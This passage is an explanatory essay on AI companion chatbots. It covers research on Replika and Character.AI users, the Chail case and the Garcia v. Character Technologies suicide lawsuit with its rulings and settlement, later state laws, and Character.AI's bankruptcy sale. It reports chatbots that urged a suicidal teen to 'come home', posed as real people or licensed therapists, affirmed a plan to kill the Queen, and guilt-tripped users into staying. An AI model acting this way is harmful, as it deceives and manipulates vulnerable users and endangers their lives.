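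The most striking evidence of a benefit comes from a survey by Maples and colleagues, published in 2024. Of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The students were lonelier than is typical but felt well supported. The 30 reports shouldn't be dismissed, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. It also covered only people who used the app, so it may have missed people who had been harmed and left.

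By contrast, in the main survey of Character.AI users, people who used the site mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, disclosed a great deal about themselves and had little human support. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users in 2025, and 244 of them also shared their chats. The survey can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of earlier loneliness, and people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the site for companionship.

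The effect may also differ from person to person. Lee and Joseph cite a survey of companion users by Liu and colleagues, which found that longer sessions were associated with more loneliness among people who wanted real friendships, but less loneliness among people who had less desire for them. An average over both groups would hide this difference. The survey shows only an association, since people who are lonelier on a given day may talk for longer.

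A newer study links the benefits to the worry that followed the 2023 update. Researchers analysed over 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 American users, according to *Близость по запросу*, a Russian radio column (Кулецкая, 2026). Users who found their companion more caring and responsive rated their own well-being higher, but they also worried more that they could not control the relationship. This too is a correlation, and contented people may be more likely to see a companion as caring.

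Laestadius and colleagues studied dependence on Replika by analysing 582 Reddit posts about the app from 2017 to 2021. According to the summary in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), they found a pattern they call "role-taking", in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they must attend to. Some users liked having a two-way relationship, while others found it stressful to be responsible for a troubled companion. The posts show what dependence can look like, but not how many users develop it or whether those users were already vulnerable.

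Dependence on a companion does not always last. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 young adults with AI partners, one participant no longer felt she needed her companion once her exams were over, and another gradually stopped using hers as she recovered from a break-up. Others left because the relationship took up too much time. Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companion. The study is too small to establish what caused people to stay or leave.

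A companion's readiness to agree can be dangerous. In December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had talked with his Replika about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he asked how to reach people inside the castle, it replied that this was "not impossible" and added, "We have to find a way." Prosecutors suggested that the chatbot had encouraged him, but a single case can't show whether he would have gone there without it.

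Companion apps also have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six apps, including Replika and Character.AI. On the apps that tried to keep users from leaving, more than a third of the replies did so, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, prior loneliness can't explain the increase. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a long conversation is poor evidence that a companion benefits its user.

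## The Setzer lawsuit and what followed for Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For months he had talked with a Character.AI character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* became an early test of whether a company must answer in court for what its chatbot tells a user, but the case was settled without a trial.

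### What Garcia alleged

Most of the public account of Sewell's last year comes from Garcia's complaint, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised in her *Order* (2025). According to the complaint, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys character. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used the app. In their last exchange, Sewell asked the character what it would say if he could "come home" right now, and it urged him to.

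Garcia blamed the design of the app as well as these messages. Some characters had sexual exchanges with Sewell, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. The app did not check users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated as suitable for children of 12. Characters imitated hesitation with sounds such as "uhm", and many insisted they were real people. The complaint also alleged that a character depends more on the company's programming and training data than on what its creator types into the form. If so, the company could not shift the blame to the user who wrote the character.

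No court established any of this. In deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. The messages are the best-documented part, because Garcia's lawyers filed screenshots, but it is much harder to show that the messages caused Sewell's death. His diagnosis doesn't show whether the app made him ill or he was already unwell and turned to it for comfort.

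In September 2025, Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed further messages from the minutes before her son's death (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She could not read them herself because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets.

### The free speech defence

Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss the whole case on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The argument rests on people's right to receive speech, whatever its source, so it does not require a chatbot to have rights. A character's replies are words that convey ideas, and the user helps to write the story. US courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits that blamed a song, film or game for a death. Courthouse News reports that the company cited cases over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Courts have reasoned that publishers who feared such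 lawsuits would remove anything that might harm the most vulnerable member of their audience, and everyone else would lose it too.

Relying on listeners' rights also let the company avoid the difficult question of whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking. Calvert (2025) points out in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* that a court need not decide this if it looks only at users' right to receive speech. Garcia had also asked for changes to how characters interact with users, so the company could argue that her case threatened the rights of millions of people who were not in court.

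The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free speech group, later argued that developers express themselves by choosing training material and adjusting the model, and that users do so by steering the conversation. It compared the Daenerys character to interactive fan fiction and to an actor in costume, both of which the First Amendment would protect.

Garcia replied that speech requires someone who intends to communicate, and that a language model has no intentions. Her lawyers cited a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, described in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025). Blackie's owners objected to paying for a business licence in Augusta, Georgia, and the appeal court declined to consider the cat's free speech rights because he was not a person. This precedent is weak against the company's main argument,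 since a right to listen need not depend on the speaker having rights. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia with a better comparison to copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created. The clinic argued that the First Amendment should treat a model's output the same way.

### Conway's ruling on speech and products

On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. She first agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. People in court can normally assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers. For example, the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that barred sales to young men. Character.AI was in a similar position because Garcia's suit could restrict what its users received.

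The company still had to show that the output was speech. Conway wrote that the company had mostly compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining *how* they are similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot.

She then turned to a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media companies' choices over which posts to show. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove a particular viewpoint carries out a human decision. She asked whether the same holds if a company lets an AI tool judge for itself which posts are "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example, so she was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage". The company could make the argument again once there was evidence.

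The other main dispute was whether Character.AI is a product. Under Florida law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but courts generally don't count words and ideas as products. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea in it. Conway likewise allowed Garcia's product claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the Character.AI app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects she cited included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

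This distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation, but less well for mannerisms. The dots that show a character "typing" are part of the app, but the model produces "uhm" in the same reply as a declaration of love. A tendency to flirt is even harder to classify because the trained persona is both a design choice and the source of the expression: a company can reduce the flirting through training, yet it appears only as words.

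In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that the lack of age checks could not be a defect, since the First Amendment barred the government from requiring them online. That argument became weaker in June 2025, a month after Conway's order, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages.

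### Which claims survived

| Claim | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app's design was dangerous | Survived, for defects in the app only |
| Negligence | The defendants released an app they knew to be risky | Survived |
| Negligence per se (breach of a protective law) | Sexual exchanges broke a Florida law protecting under-16s | Survived |
| Failure to warn | Garcia would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | Survived |
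| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters posed as real people and licensed therapists | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from Sewell's fees and data | Survived |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

A wrongful death claim also went ahead. Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for it, and because the conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present.

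The deceptive practices claim comes closest to Anthropic's rule against Claude denying that it is an AI. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia did allege that he believed the characters were real. Goldman objects that a character's claims about itself are part of the fiction, not marketing. That is a fair point when users understand that the character is fictional, but a 14-year-old may not understand that.

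Google had not run the app, but Conway let Garcia pursue the company on two main theories. The first is that Google made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google and that Google helped integrate its technology into the app. The second is that Google knowingly assisted a wrong. Google's own researchers had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and Google later supplied computing services suited to Character.AI's needs. Google replied that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

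Goldman worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever others build with it. A business like the lamp shop in the first section would then probably have fewer models to rent and face stricter terms. But Garcia alleged much closer involvement than just selling access to a model.

The two founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Conway refused to dismiss them at that point. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on the question and allowed the founders to raise it again after 90 days, which they did later that year.

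### Critics, defenders and the settlement

Critics focused on the passage about speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the most damaging point. It notes that Barrett was writing about companies' decisions to promote or remove other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new text. Conway had also just accepted that the rights at issue belonged to users, so it was odd to ask whether a human had made an editorial choice. FIRE added that if output is not speech, a government could ban AI systems from criticising officials. Goldman considers it indisputable that words strung together are speech.

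Tech Justice Law Project, a group that represented Garcia, praised the ruling in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) for reaching a different question. It described the core issue as whether the model is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people. The Colorado clinic had argued that a court could not settle the First Amendment issues before it had any evidence.

The order is easier to defend as a decision to wait for evidence than as an account of what speech is. FIRE, one of its critics, argued that output must be speech because people are suing AI companies for defamation, and only speech can defame. But those lawsuits also show that a company may be liable for speech. If Conway had accepted that the output was speech, the case would not have ended automatically, but Garcia would have had to show that her claims fell within an exception or did not depend on what the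 characters said.

Character.AI asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. FIRE supported the request, as did two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway declined to consider outside briefs. In July 2025 she also denied the request, partly because the case would continue even if the higher court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

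In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases brought by families, including Garcia's. The others came from New York, Colorado and Texas, where parents had sued in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, whether its design was defective or whether Google shared responsibility. Nor did an appeals court rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech, and Conway's order does not bind other judges.

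The same dispute has since come up again in Florida, in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product. One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

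### Changes to the app and the state lawsuits

Character.AI announced new suicide-prevention resources and protections for children on the day Garcia sued. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for under-18s, trained to be more cautious about romantic content. It also added filters, a notice after an hour of use, and stronger disclaimers on characters with names such as "therapist". The new model was the most fundamental of these changes because it altered the trained persona underlying every character a teenager might open, regardless of what the character's creator had written.

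A year later the company gave up on making open-ended chat suitable for minors and, after a few weeks of daily time limits, ended it for under-18s in November 2025. It also introduced new age checks. Teenagers could still use characters in restricted formats such as guided stories. The ban removes the risk for teenagers identified as minors, but those who pass as adults still get the adult model.

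Despite these steps, Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, accusing the company of exposing children to harm. Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that claimed to hold medical licences. Pennsylvania can object to the false claims themselves without proving that they led to a death, which is the hardest part of Garcia's case. The company's most likely defence is that everyone understands such characters to be fictional. That defence is more convincing for a doctor in a hospital romance than for one that advises a user with real symptoms.

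### Companion-chatbot laws

New York and California have passed laws that include some of what Garcia wanted. Both laws apply to companion chatbots generally, so they cover Replika as well as Character.AI.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must try to detect signs of either and refer the user to crisis services | Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services |
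| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled |
| Extra duties for minors | None | Disclosure that it is an AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

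California's extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives a company little reason to find out. Neither law stops a company from offering adults a chatbot that plays a devoted romantic partner.

Of the two main protections, disclosing that a chatbot is not human is probably weaker than a duty to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, which addresses the danger more directly. Replika's users knew they were talking to software, and many still grieved when it changed. Garcia testified that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help.

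### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. By then it faced private lawsuits as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually keep enforcing their laws.

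In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it had asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. People with claims over past harm would then generally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, not the buyer. A persona can therefore continue under a new owner after the company that made it no longer exists.

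The sale also raised the question of who would get users' conversations. State attorneys general told the court that it should protect minors and private chats before approving any sale. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but the company's draft sale contract omitted all nine (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The court later ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale (Cedar News, *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale*, 2026).

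On 2 December, the company named the auction's two winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. The bidder is a new company owned by an investment fund, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain of Character.AI's legal claims. By comparison, Garcia's complaint valued Google's 2024 licensing deal with the company at $2.7 billion.

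The court must approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. Character.AI disputes that the deal is a sale of data, because the buyer will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. Under the terms, the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. That exclusion depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and its announcement does not address chats that adult users wrote as minors.
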